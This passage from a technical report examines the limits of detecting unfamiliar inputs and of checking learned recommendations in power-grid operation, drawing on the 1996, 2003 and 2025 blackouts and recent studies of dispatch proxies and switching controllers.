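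The limit also applies only to the kind of unfamiliar case that was tested. A detector that missed none of the rainy episodes could still miss every foggy one. To cover a whole class of changes, engineers have to sample from that class. A power grid with 50 lines, for example, can lose three of them in 19,600 ways. If engineers simulated a state for each of 299 randomly chosen combinations and the detector missed none, they could be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than 196 of the 19,600 at the loads they had tested.

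Storms tend to take out neighbouring lines, and maintenance crews avoid combinations that planners consider dangerous, so real outages are not a random sample of combinations. If the detector is weakest on the combinations that storms cause, its miss rate in service could be well above 1 percent, so engineers should sample likely combinations more often or calculate a separate limit for them. None of these limits would apply to the failed relay channel at the invented station, because that failure does not change the grid readings or any p-value calculated from them.

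## Which departures cannot be seen in the input data?

A detector that uses only inputs, such as loads, flows, voltages and line statuses, can't detect when the same inputs start to lead to a different outcome, as with the failed relay channel at the hypothetical power station. It can only detect changes in the inputs themselves.

### Two states and a slower relay

Suppose the station sends 500 MW in 80 percent of hours and 700 MW in the other 20 percent, always over two lines. Its relays normally clear a fault in 0.20 seconds. Then a communication channel fails, and backup protection takes 0.30 seconds to clear a fault.

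| Power sent | Share of hours | Critical clearing time | Fault lasts 0.20 s | Fault lasts 0.30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 80% | 0.38 s | Stays in step | Stays in step |
| 700 MW | 20% | 0.27 s | Stays in step | Falls out of step |

A tool trained before the failure calls both states stable, so it is now wrong in 20 percent of hours. Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of the hours at 500 MW and 6 percent of those at 700 MW. If a(x) is the probability of an alarm for input x, and P(x) is how often that input occurs, the alarm rate is

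Σ a(x)·P(x) = 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.02

Neither a(x) nor P(x) depends on the relay, so the rate is 2 percent before and after the failure. The same argument applies to a test that accumulates a year of inputs, provided the failure does not change the joint distribution of the whole sequence.

Researchers who study changing data streams call a change in the inputs *virtual drift* and a change in the outcomes for given inputs *real drift*. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a system without access to outcomes can detect virtual drift, or a mixture of the two, but not real drift alone. Even when the system detects a mixture, an engineer can misread the alarm. If a storm damages the relay channel and shifts the station's load, the detector may flag the load. An engineer who then simulates the new load but keeps the normal relay time will find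 nothing wrong and dismiss the alarm.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposed a way to track changes in outcomes without observing the outcomes themselves. It criticised earlier methods for ignoring the classifier and reacting to any change in the inputs, even one that did not affect classification. Taking the classifier into account could reduce these false alarms. But a fixed classifier gives the same answer to the same input, so in the relay example its answers would not change either.

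### When can a detector be learned at all?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when an algorithm can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as the examples accumulate, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can do this for all possible combinations, because the two kinds of input overlap in some of them.

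Suppose 700 MW occurs under both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. A detector should flag it if most of those cases are unfamiliar and accept it if most are familiar. The training examples are all familiar, so they give no information about how common the unfamiliar cases are. In the relay example, the overlap is complete. If the channel were broken in half of all hours, any detector that used only the station's readings would be wrong half the time on average.

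Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Any finite archive has gaps where unfamiliar inputs could lie. For example, if an archive contains states at 598 and 602 MW, we can't tell from it whether 600 MW is familiar.

They then looked for further assumptions that make detection possible. In the table, "fixed sample size" means a number of examples, which engineers could calculate in advance, that is enough for every case the assumptions allow.

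| Assumption about the inputs | Learnable? | With a fixed sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar never coincide | No | No |
| They are always more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and the probability density of one kind varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex | No, with two or more measurements | No |
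| As above, and the familiar inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

(A convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.)

Their basic method accepts an input only if the examples rule out its being unfamiliar. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance τ apart, the method accepts everything within τ of a stored case and flags the rest. This is the nearest-distance measure with a threshold, and it never misses an unfamiliar input if that assumption holds. It raises many false alarms until the stored cases cover the familiar region. Covering it with only five evenly spaced values for each of ten independent measurements would take 5¹⁰ cases, or almost ten million. Engineers also have to know τ, and no theorem gives its value for a power grid.

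Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have such helpful properties. The simulated rain in the braking experiment may be an example, since it visibly altered the camera images. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. The theory helps even less with the relay, because every row of the table assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide.

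### Evidence from outside the inputs

Observed outcomes can reveal real drift. Most drift detectors monitor a running record of correct and incorrect predictions, according to *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), so they need the true answers promptly. At the invented station, a true answer requires a short circuit. A fault in a randomly chosen hour has a 20 percent chance of exposing the slow relay, so it would take 14 faults to have a 95 percent chance of at least one exposure:

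1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.956

With two severe faults a year near the station, that takes seven years, and the fault that reveals the problem also throws the station out of step. Simulated outcomes cannot replace real ones if the simulator still assumes 0.20 seconds.

A technician who tests the relay channel can find the failure in one visit. If the test result is added to the data as a new column, a failure that had changed only the outcomes also changes the inputs, where a detector can detect it. The same would be true of generator status, which the Slovenian matching rule did not use. However, someone has to know which column to add, and a test result describes the equipment only on the day of the test.

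After a disturbance, engineers can also give a simulator the measured starting state and the known sequence of events, then check whether it reproduces what the instruments recorded. If the starting state is right and the result is wrong, the fault must lie in the model or in the assumed events. Minor disturbances are useful for this too, so engineers don't have to wait for a blackout.

Three large blackouts show how such departures arise on real grids and what information a detector would have had. None involved a test of a learned detector, so they provide no miss or false-alarm rates.

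### Western North America, 1996: the model was wrong

On 10 August 1996, the western grid broke into four islands, losing 30,390 MW of load and cutting power to 7.49 million customers. Edwards (1996), in *Written Statement from The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power*, told a congressional subcommittee that a wet winter had led to unusually high hydroelectric output in the Pacific Northwest. This created flow patterns that planners had considered unlikely, and the grid "may have been operated in a state which had not been studied". In particular, nobody had identified how severe the effects of losing one 500-kilovolt line, Keeler–Allston, could be.

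A detector that compared power flows with past ones might have flagged this part of the problem, but it could not have flagged another part that Edwards's testimony describes. After an earlier breakup on 2 July, engineers ran new studies and set limits they believed were safe. Those studies may have overestimated how much reactive power the generators could supply. They also left out the uncontrolled loss of generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant while they were supplying a lot of reactive power, although three had tripped on 2 July. On 10 August, thirteen McNary generators tripped one after another.

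Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, repeated the outage in a simulator. They set the starting power flows from control-room measurements made during the outage and applied the recorded sequence of failures. With the standard model data supplied by the region's utilities, the simulated grid remained stable and its oscillations died away, but on the real grid the oscillations grew until the lines to California disconnected. The simulated dip in frequency was also only 60 percent as deep as the recorded one.

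The team then changed the models in five ways. They represented the controls of a long direct-current line in detail, added the automatic controls that raise output when frequency falls, stopped large steam generators from responding faster than their boilers allow, and modelled voltage control at the lower Columbia River plants. The simulation still showed too much damping, so they replaced the simple load models with a mixture that included electric motors. The table compares the result with the recordings, and negative damping means that oscillations grow.

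| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Simulated with revised models |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillations begin | 0.266 Hz, about 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After generators raise output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the breakup | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

At −7.62 percent, each swing is about 60 percent larger than the one before, and a new one comes every 4.6 seconds.

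The close agreement is good evidence that the standard data were wrong, but weaker evidence that each of the five changes was right, because the team adjusted the models until they matched this one event, and another combination might have matched it too. A stronger test would be whether the revised models could reproduce a different disturbance without further adjustment. Utilities adopted the changes for their transfer studies only as an interim measure, while a larger programme checked the data for individual power plants.

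A learned tool's archive, if simulated with the standard data, could have contained a state like that of 10 August wrongly labelled "stable". Even if a detector had flagged the state as unfamiliar and referred it for a full simulation, referral protects an operator only if the reference method is right, and the simulator would have used the same data.

Recordings also help only if somebody acts on them. Hauer and Dagle (1999), in *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events*, found that engineers had reported all the technical problems behind the August breakup to the regional council in earlier years. The council had since forgotten them and lost much of the expertise needed to fix them. Hauer had worked on the earlier efforts to reduce these planning uncertainties, so the review is partly a judgement on warnings from Hauer's own circle.

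### Ohio, 2003: the readings were out of date

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in northeastern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. NERC's final report of July 2004 describes a failure in the information reaching the people and programs meant to check the grid.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working at 14:14. The computer staff learned of a wider server failure at 14:54 and restarted the servers, but did not test whether alarms were working again. When the Chamberlin–Harding line tripped at 15:05, the operators received no alarm. Other displays in the control room still showed the line's status, but nobody had reason to look. The operators did not begin to suspect the alarm software until more than 90 minutes after it stopped working.

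The regional coordinator, MISO, had separate tools that should have provided a second check. One took its list of line outages from a shared database that utilities did not have to update in real time. With current line status, it would have shown by 15:10 that losing a second line would overload a third. That was 56 minutes before the Sammis–Star line tripped, after which the cascade was almost impossible to stop. MISO's state estimator also lacked the current status of lines elsewhere that went out at 12:12 and 14:02, so it failed to solve correctly after those outages. This left the contingency analysis without the solved estimate it needed to run.

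Unlike in the relay example, the grid's configuration had changed, and accurate inputs would have shown the change. A detector connected to the outdated outage list would have compared an earlier configuration with its archive and might well have classified it as familiar. No statistical guarantee covers that error, because the p-value applies to the record the detector receives.

The data systems did, however, show two signs of trouble. The state estimator had large mismatches between the measurements and the modelled grid, and it failed to reach a solution. A system that treated an unsolved estimate as grounds for referral would have raised an alert hours before the cascade, though only about a data problem.

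The other sign was the silence of the alarms. NERC's investigators would have expected scores of routine alarms in the 90 minutes when none arrived. If 40 is typical and they arrive independently, the chance of none in ten minutes is about 1 percent:

exp(−40 × 10/90) ≈ 0.012

Real alarms come in bursts, so a practical test would have to wait longer. A simpler solution is to send a test message at regular intervals and raise a warning if one doesn't arrive. FirstEnergy had no such check on its alarm software.

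### Spain and Portugal, 2025: equipment behaved differently

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, rising voltage disconnected one group of generators after another in Spain, and the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. A 49-member panel of experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, and the table lists those that concern how equipment behaved.

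| Equipment | What the panel found | Did it depart from requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional generators | Some did not keep their reactive power in line with its reference value for 75 percent of the time | Yes, unless they had exemptions |
| Overvoltage protection at power plants | Many settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs | In some cases |
| Large renewable plants | They kept reactive power in fixed proportion to output and did not respond to voltage | Not in itself |
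| Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and lower voltage | About 58 percent of capacity was connected, and operators could not switch in the rest by hand in time | No such finding |

Planners could have known about the behaviour in the third row, since Spanish rules provided for it. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, about 500 MW of large renewable generation reduced its output in the minute before the collapse. These plants were absorbing reactive power, so as their output fell they absorbed less and the voltage rose. The first two rows matter more for input-only detection, because a snapshot of the grid may not show a plant's settings or its response to the next rise in voltage.

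In the first major disconnection, for example, overvoltage protection on a transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, cite a voltage of 417.9 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt grid just before the trip, below both the 420-kilovolt limit used in much of Europe and Spain's 435-kilovolt limit. They point out that overvoltage relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer, which may differ from the voltage grid operators monitor.

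In an invented example, two plants connect to the grid at 418 kilovolts through step-down transformers. One transformer has a ratio of 400 to 220, which gives 230 kilovolts on the plant's side if we ignore losses. The other has an adjustable tap set to raise that voltage by 5 percent, to 241 kilovolts. If both plants' relays trip at 240 kilovolts, only the second plant disconnects, although the operator's reading is the same for both. A detector would need the tap position and the relay setting to tell the plants apart.

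The briefing contains no finding on whether an earlier study covered the state of the grid at 12:32. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had made its usual daily calculations on the assumption that every generator met its obligations. It also argued that events went far beyond the N-1 criterion, under which a grid must survive the loss of any single element. Red Eléctrica has an interest in defending its planning, but its account and the panel's findings together show that the daily calculations relied on an assumption that probably did not hold for some generators. They don't show whether calculations using the generators' actual behaviour would have revealed the danger.

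Some of the conditions on the day of the blackout were visible in advance. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, which summarises the Spanish government's inquiry, reports that fewer synchronous plants were connected than at any time since the start of the year. If a conformal test had ranked that day's count of connected plants against those of the 117 earlier days of 2025, with no ties, the p-value would have been 1/118, or about 0.008, and a test at the 1 percent level would have raised an alarm. But this score is easy to choose in hindsight, and some day in any period must have the lowest count. Solar and wind output were normal for the season, so a score based on them would probably not have raised an alarm.

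Investigators also had trouble establishing what some equipment did. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why certain generators tripped before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. Other records lacked accurate time stamps, and the list of trips may be incomplete. Engineers therefore can't validate models of those plants against this event the way Kosterev and colleagues validated models against the 1996 outage.

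Albustami and Taha propose handling such gaps with a physical model that calculates the voltage at each relay after a possible event. Where relay settings or measurements are uncertain, the method uses upper and lower bounds, and it flags plants whose data are too poor to show that they are safe. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-bus grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, no plant that it classified as safe tripped within the period studied. The method abstains because knowledge of the equipment is missing, rather than because the grid is far from past states. It still requires bounds that contain the true settings, and a plant owner who reports the wrong setting could make its result wrong.

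Ordinary operation may have provided some of the missing evidence before the blackout. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, describes frequent earlier disconnections in Spain due to overvoltage protection. Engineers could have compared each disconnection with the plant's required settings. The panel now recommends a routine check after every unexpected generator trip, even if it causes no wider disturbance.

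## When can the recommended action be checked instead?

The detectors described so far test whether a case is familiar. Sometimes engineers can check the recommended action instead. A learned tool proposes an action, a program checks it against the grid's equations and limits, and a slower method takes over if the action fails. Errors on unfamiliar cases are then acceptable as long as the check rejects the bad actions. This saves time only when checking an action is much quicker than finding one.

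### Proving that a dispatch is cheap enough

Economic dispatch means choosing generator outputs that together meet demand at the lowest cost, within the limits of the generators and lines. Market operators in the United States solve this problem every five minutes (Van Hentenryck, *Optimization Learning*, 2025). A neural network trained on solved examples is faster, but its outputs are estimates that almost always break some constraint on new cases. A repair step can correct the simpler violations.

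Suppose generator A costs $20 per megawatt-hour and generator B costs $50. Each can produce up to 600 MW, and demand is 900 MW. The network outputs 588 MW for A and 252 MW for B, which is 60 MW too little. Together the generators have 360 MW of unused capacity, so the repair step raises each generator's output by a sixth of its unused capacity. The result, 590 MW from A and 310 MW from B, meets demand and costs $27,300 an hour.

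Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, show how to bound the distance from the lowest possible cost without solving the problem. A second network predicts prices, and duality theory turns those prices into a cost that no dispatch can beat. With a single price λ and no line limits, the bound is

lowest possible cost ≥ λ·D − Σᵢ Kᵢ·max(0, λ − cᵢ)

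where D is demand, Kᵢ is a generator's capacity and cᵢ is its cost per megawatt-hour. To see why, imagine that customers pay λ for every megawatt-hour. The generators' total cost equals their revenue, λ·D, minus their profit, and the sum in the formula is the largest profit they could make at that price. The inequality holds at any price, so a poor prediction lowers the bound but never makes it false.

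The program divides the difference between the dispatch's cost and the bound by the bound. If the result is above a threshold that the user has chosen, a conventional solver takes over. The table uses a threshold of 2 percent. (The cheapest dispatch is 600 MW from A and 300 MW from B, at $27,000.)

| Output of A and B | Cost | Predicted price | Bound | Proven gap | True gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
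| 590 and 310 MW | $27,300 | $49.50 | $26,850 | 1.7% | 1.1% | Accept |
| 590 and 310 MW | $27,300 | $49.00 | $26,700 | 2.2% | 1.1% | Call the solver |
| 560 and 340 MW | $28,200 | $50.00 | $27,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% | Call the solver |

In the second row, the dispatch is good but the predicted price is poor, so the program calls the solver unnecessarily. The program can't make the opposite error of accepting a poor dispatch if the equations and data are right, because any dispatch that passes is then within 2 percent of the lowest cost.

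This proof does not depend on the training data. Unfamiliar demand may produce worse predictions, but these lead to more solver calls, not to worse accepted answers. The same should be true after a line goes out of service if engineers update the equations, though Klamkin and colleagues varied only demand. The check also catches failures on familiar inputs, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs is not designed to flag. Earlier studies had found that such networks could have an average cost gap below 1 percent and a worst-case gap above 100 percent, even within the range of the training data.

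Klamkin and colleagues tested the method on three large grids, each with 240,000 new demand patterns, enough to cover every hour of a day under 10,000 scenarios. The table shows how many times faster the method was than a conventional solver running on 24 processors.

| Grid | Conventional solver | Speedup at 0.5% gap | Speedup at 1% gap | Speedup at 2% gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | 91 s | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
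| 2,869 buses | 200 s | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 buses | 711 s | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

At a guaranteed gap of 2 percent, the speedup was more than 1,000 on every grid. On the largest, the whole batch took about 0.64 seconds, the time the networks alone take, so almost every answer must have passed. At 0.5 percent on the smallest grid, the speedup was 1.9, which implies that about half the cases went to the solver. The team had trained these networks to bring the gap below 1 percent, with no reward for reducing it further. Networks trained simply to minimise the gap were 82 to 168 times faster than the solver at 0.5 percent.

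The speedup matters mainly for large batches. On the largest grid, the conventional solver needs only about 0.07 seconds of processor time per case, so an operator who wants one dispatch every five minutes would hardly notice the difference. The figures also exclude the time to set up each problem for the solver, and are calculated as if the work divided perfectly among the processors.

The certificate covers only cost. The model doesn't include contingencies, voltages or generator dynamics, so a single fault could still cause problems on the grid under a certified dispatch. Line limits are also soft, as they are in US market software. A dispatch may exceed them, but this adds a heavy penalty to its cost, so a 2 percent gap leaves room for only a very small avoidable overload.

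### Handing over when the model is uncertain

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, also pairs a learned controller with an optimiser, but uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to switch between them. The controller runs a distribution network, the lower-voltage grid that delivers power to customers. It learned by trying actions in a simulator and favouring those that earned more reward (reinforcement learning). The reward rises as operating cost falls, with penalties for breaking voltage or loading limits.

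Several networks each predict a probability distribution for the future reward of the proposed action. The uncertainty score is the average squared distance between these distributions and their average. If three networks predict distributions of the same shape centred on 10, 12 and 14, the average is centred on 12 and the score is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. When the score reaches a threshold, the optimiser chooses the action.

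Zhang set the threshold by comparing the controller with a reference policy on held-out states. A state was critical if the controller did much worse there, by losing reward or breaking limits. The threshold is a low quantile of the critical states' uncertainty scores. With 200 critical states and a tolerated miss rate of 10 percent, the threshold would be near the 20th lowest score, and the optimiser would take over in about 180 of those states.

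Zhang's rule calibrates on known failures, so it limits missed failures, whereas conformal anomaly tests limit false alarms. The limit applies only to failures like those in the calibration set, which came from invented disturbances such as load surges, lost solar output and price spikes. A new kind of failure could have a low score if the networks agree on a wrong prediction, as the three models did for the one-line case at the invented power station.

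With a tolerated miss rate of 10 percent, the optimiser took over in 75.8 percent of held-out episodes, each a simulated day. This removed 94.0 percent of the excess constraint violations in critical states and recovered 90.7 percent of the lost reward. At 20 percent, it took over in 61.5 percent of episodes and removed 88.0 percent of the excess violations. Handing over the same shares of episodes at random would remove about 76 and 62 percent of the excess violations, so the score does help, but most of the reduction comes from how often the optimiser takes over.

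Zhang also compared the score with measures of distance from the training data. In the table, separation is the probability that a random unfamiliar episode scores higher than a random familiar one. The last two columns show rank correlations with the harm done in unfamiliar episodes.

| Score | Separation | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with excess violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among networks | 0.971 to 0.986 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
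| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.976 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | −0.16 | 0.08 |

All three scores detect unfamiliar episodes about equally well. Only disagreement helps much in predicting which ones will go badly, which an operator with limited solver time needs to know.

Neither the score nor the threshold tests whether the controller's action is feasible. An engineer could test this by running a power-flow calculation on each proposed action before accepting it. Some of Zhang's unfamiliar episodes involve false sensor readings. Handing over to the optimiser may not help in these episodes, since in service it would probably read the same false data. The optimiser also plans one step at a time, so it may drain a battery that the network will need later in the day.

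### Accuracy and feasibility under heavy load

A learned method's predictions can be very accurate in normal conditions but useless on a heavily loaded grid. In *ML-OPF-Bench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared learned methods for optimal power flow, which adds the network's physical equations to economic dispatch. They trained the methods on a 118-bus grid under typical loads, then tested them, without retraining, on a heavily loaded version of the grid with different operating limits.

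The table shows the error in generator output and the overload on the worst line, averaged over the heavy-load cases. The full equations include voltages and reactive power, which the linear version omits. The penalty network was trained with a penalty for violating limits.

| Method | Error, typical load | Error, heavy load | Worst overload, heavy load | Time per case, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
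| Plain network, full equations | 0.31% | 87.1% | 124% | 13 ms |
| Penalty network, full equations | 1.09% | 69.1% | 257% | 13 ms |
| Penalty network with solver recovery, full equations | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% | 600 ms |
| Penalty network, linear equations | 0.36% | 66.4% | 212% | 0.4 ms |
| Penalty network with projection, linear equations | 0.42% | 13.2% | 0% | 7 ms |

An overload of 124 percent means the worst line carried more than twice its rating. Training with penalties did not prevent such failures. Only the two methods with a correction step kept violations low. The first, projection, moves the network's answer to the nearest dispatch that satisfies the linear constraints. The second, solver recovery, checks the answer and re-solves the whole problem if the answer breaks a limit. Both steps used the new operating limits, which the networks had never received, so part of their advantage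 came from better information.

Cost was a misleading guide to whether a dispatch respected network limits. Under heavy load, the plain network's dispatches appeared about 26 percent cheaper than the optimum because they violated the limits that make the optimum expensive. Under typical loads on a 300-bus grid modeled with linear equations, simple regression came within 0.003 percent of the lowest cost but still violated network limits.

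Solver recovery can also make the learned tool redundant. Even under typical loads, every test case failed the check, so the solver ran every time. On the 118-bus grid, prediction and recovery took 564 milliseconds, while a conventional solver alone took 433. On the 300-bus grid, recovery failed in 108 of 1,000 cases, and the method then returned the original answer, which had already failed the check. A safer design would report that it has no valid answer.

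The dispatch method of Klamkin and colleagues avoids most of these solver calls because it repairs small errors first and then accepts a stated amount of extra cost. This is easier because their problem is linear. With the full equations, small violations of voltage or reactive-power limits are harder to repair, and a check that allows no violations may reject nearly every recommended action.

### Simulating a switching action first

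Opening a line or rearranging the connections in a substation can relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost, but the number of possible actions is very large. RTE, the French transmission operator, has run competitions for learned switching controllers since 2019. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reviews them. One of the two winning controllers in 2019 ranks the possible actions, simulates the top few and takes the best. Most later entries also simulate actions before choosing one, and usually do nothing until a line's loading passes a threshold.

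Some successful entries barely needed the learned part. Whenever the grid was in danger, the 2021 runner-up simulated all 208 actions on a shortlist and chose the one with the lowest maximum line loading. In 2022, the second-placed team searched a shortlist by brute force after failing to do better with reinforcement learning. The third-placed team used 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions combined with changes in generation.

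A learned ranking becomes more useful as the check becomes more thorough, because fewer actions can be checked in time. The competition's basic rules require only that the grid survive as it is, whereas real operators must also be ready for the loss of any single element. Suppose a grid has 50 lines and each power-flow calculation takes 10 milliseconds. Testing 208 actions against the loss of each line takes about 10,400 calculations, or 104 seconds, which fits into the competition's five-minute steps. Testing the 65,000 or so actions in the 2020 competition would take about nine hours. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) also describes how simulating more candidates makes a controller safer but slower.

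Engineers can also check the configurations in advance. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) proposes a shortlist of switching configurations that engineers would validate for stability and for the loss of single elements before operators used any of them. Choosing among four configurations took less than two hours in each simulated case, while optimising the configuration at every time step took more than two days and reduced costs only slightly more. A controller limited to such a list can't switch the grid into an unstudied configuration, but unfamiliar loads could still take the grid outside the conditions that were studied.

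Power-flow checks also miss the transients that occur during switching. In a nine-bus simulation in *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a plan that ignored these transients caused clear oscillations after switching. Finding such problems requires simulating how the grid's state changes over time.

### When the check or the fallback fails

A check can approve a bad action if its model of the grid is wrong, as the engineers' models were in 1996. Wang (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Certified Repair for Physics-Constrained Decisions under Localized Model Misspecification*, put errors into the line data of six test grids. When an exact solver used the faulty data, its dispatches were feasible on the true grid in only 48.1 percent of cases. Wang's method raised this to 97.9 percent by comparing the model's predictions with measurements, correcting the components that disagree and adding a safety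 margin where doubt remains. It works only if the errors affect a few components and show up in past measurements.

Transient stability has no quick check comparable to the cost bound, so an engineer has to run the slow simulation that the learned tool was meant to avoid. Bugaje and colleagues give a time of 56 seconds per simulation for a large system, so one computer can run about 32 in half an hour. An operator could simulate the faults with the shortest predicted clearing times. This would catch some errors, but it would miss a dangerous fault that the tool wrongly rated as safe, because that fault would not be simulated.

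The fallback also needs enough capacity for surges in referrals, because a change in the grid can make many predictions fail at once. Suppose an operator wanted to repeat the 240,000-case batch on the 9,241-bus grid every five minutes. With a 1 percent threshold, the batch normally takes less than a second. If every case went to the solver, the 24 processors would need almost 12 minutes. They could finish in time only if no more than about 42 percent of cases went to the solver. The Slovenian tool of Cerar and colleagues referred 81 percent of states, so it would routinely have exceeded that share.

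Human operators have even less spare capacity. In the 2021 switching competition, controllers could raise an alarm to ask a human operator for help, but a limited "attention budget" restricted how often they could do so. An alarm earned points if it came a reasonable time before a failure, and more if it named the right one of three areas. The winning controller tried several remedies first. If one switching action didn't solve the problem, it tried a sequence of them, then changes in generation, and finally disconnecting lines.

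Each extra attempt uses time that the next method may need. Engineers can test whether enough time remains by replaying a severe disturbance with every case referred and measuring how long the last answer takes. If it arrives too late, the operator needs a prepared action that involves no new calculation, such as the return to proven limits that R4 once required.
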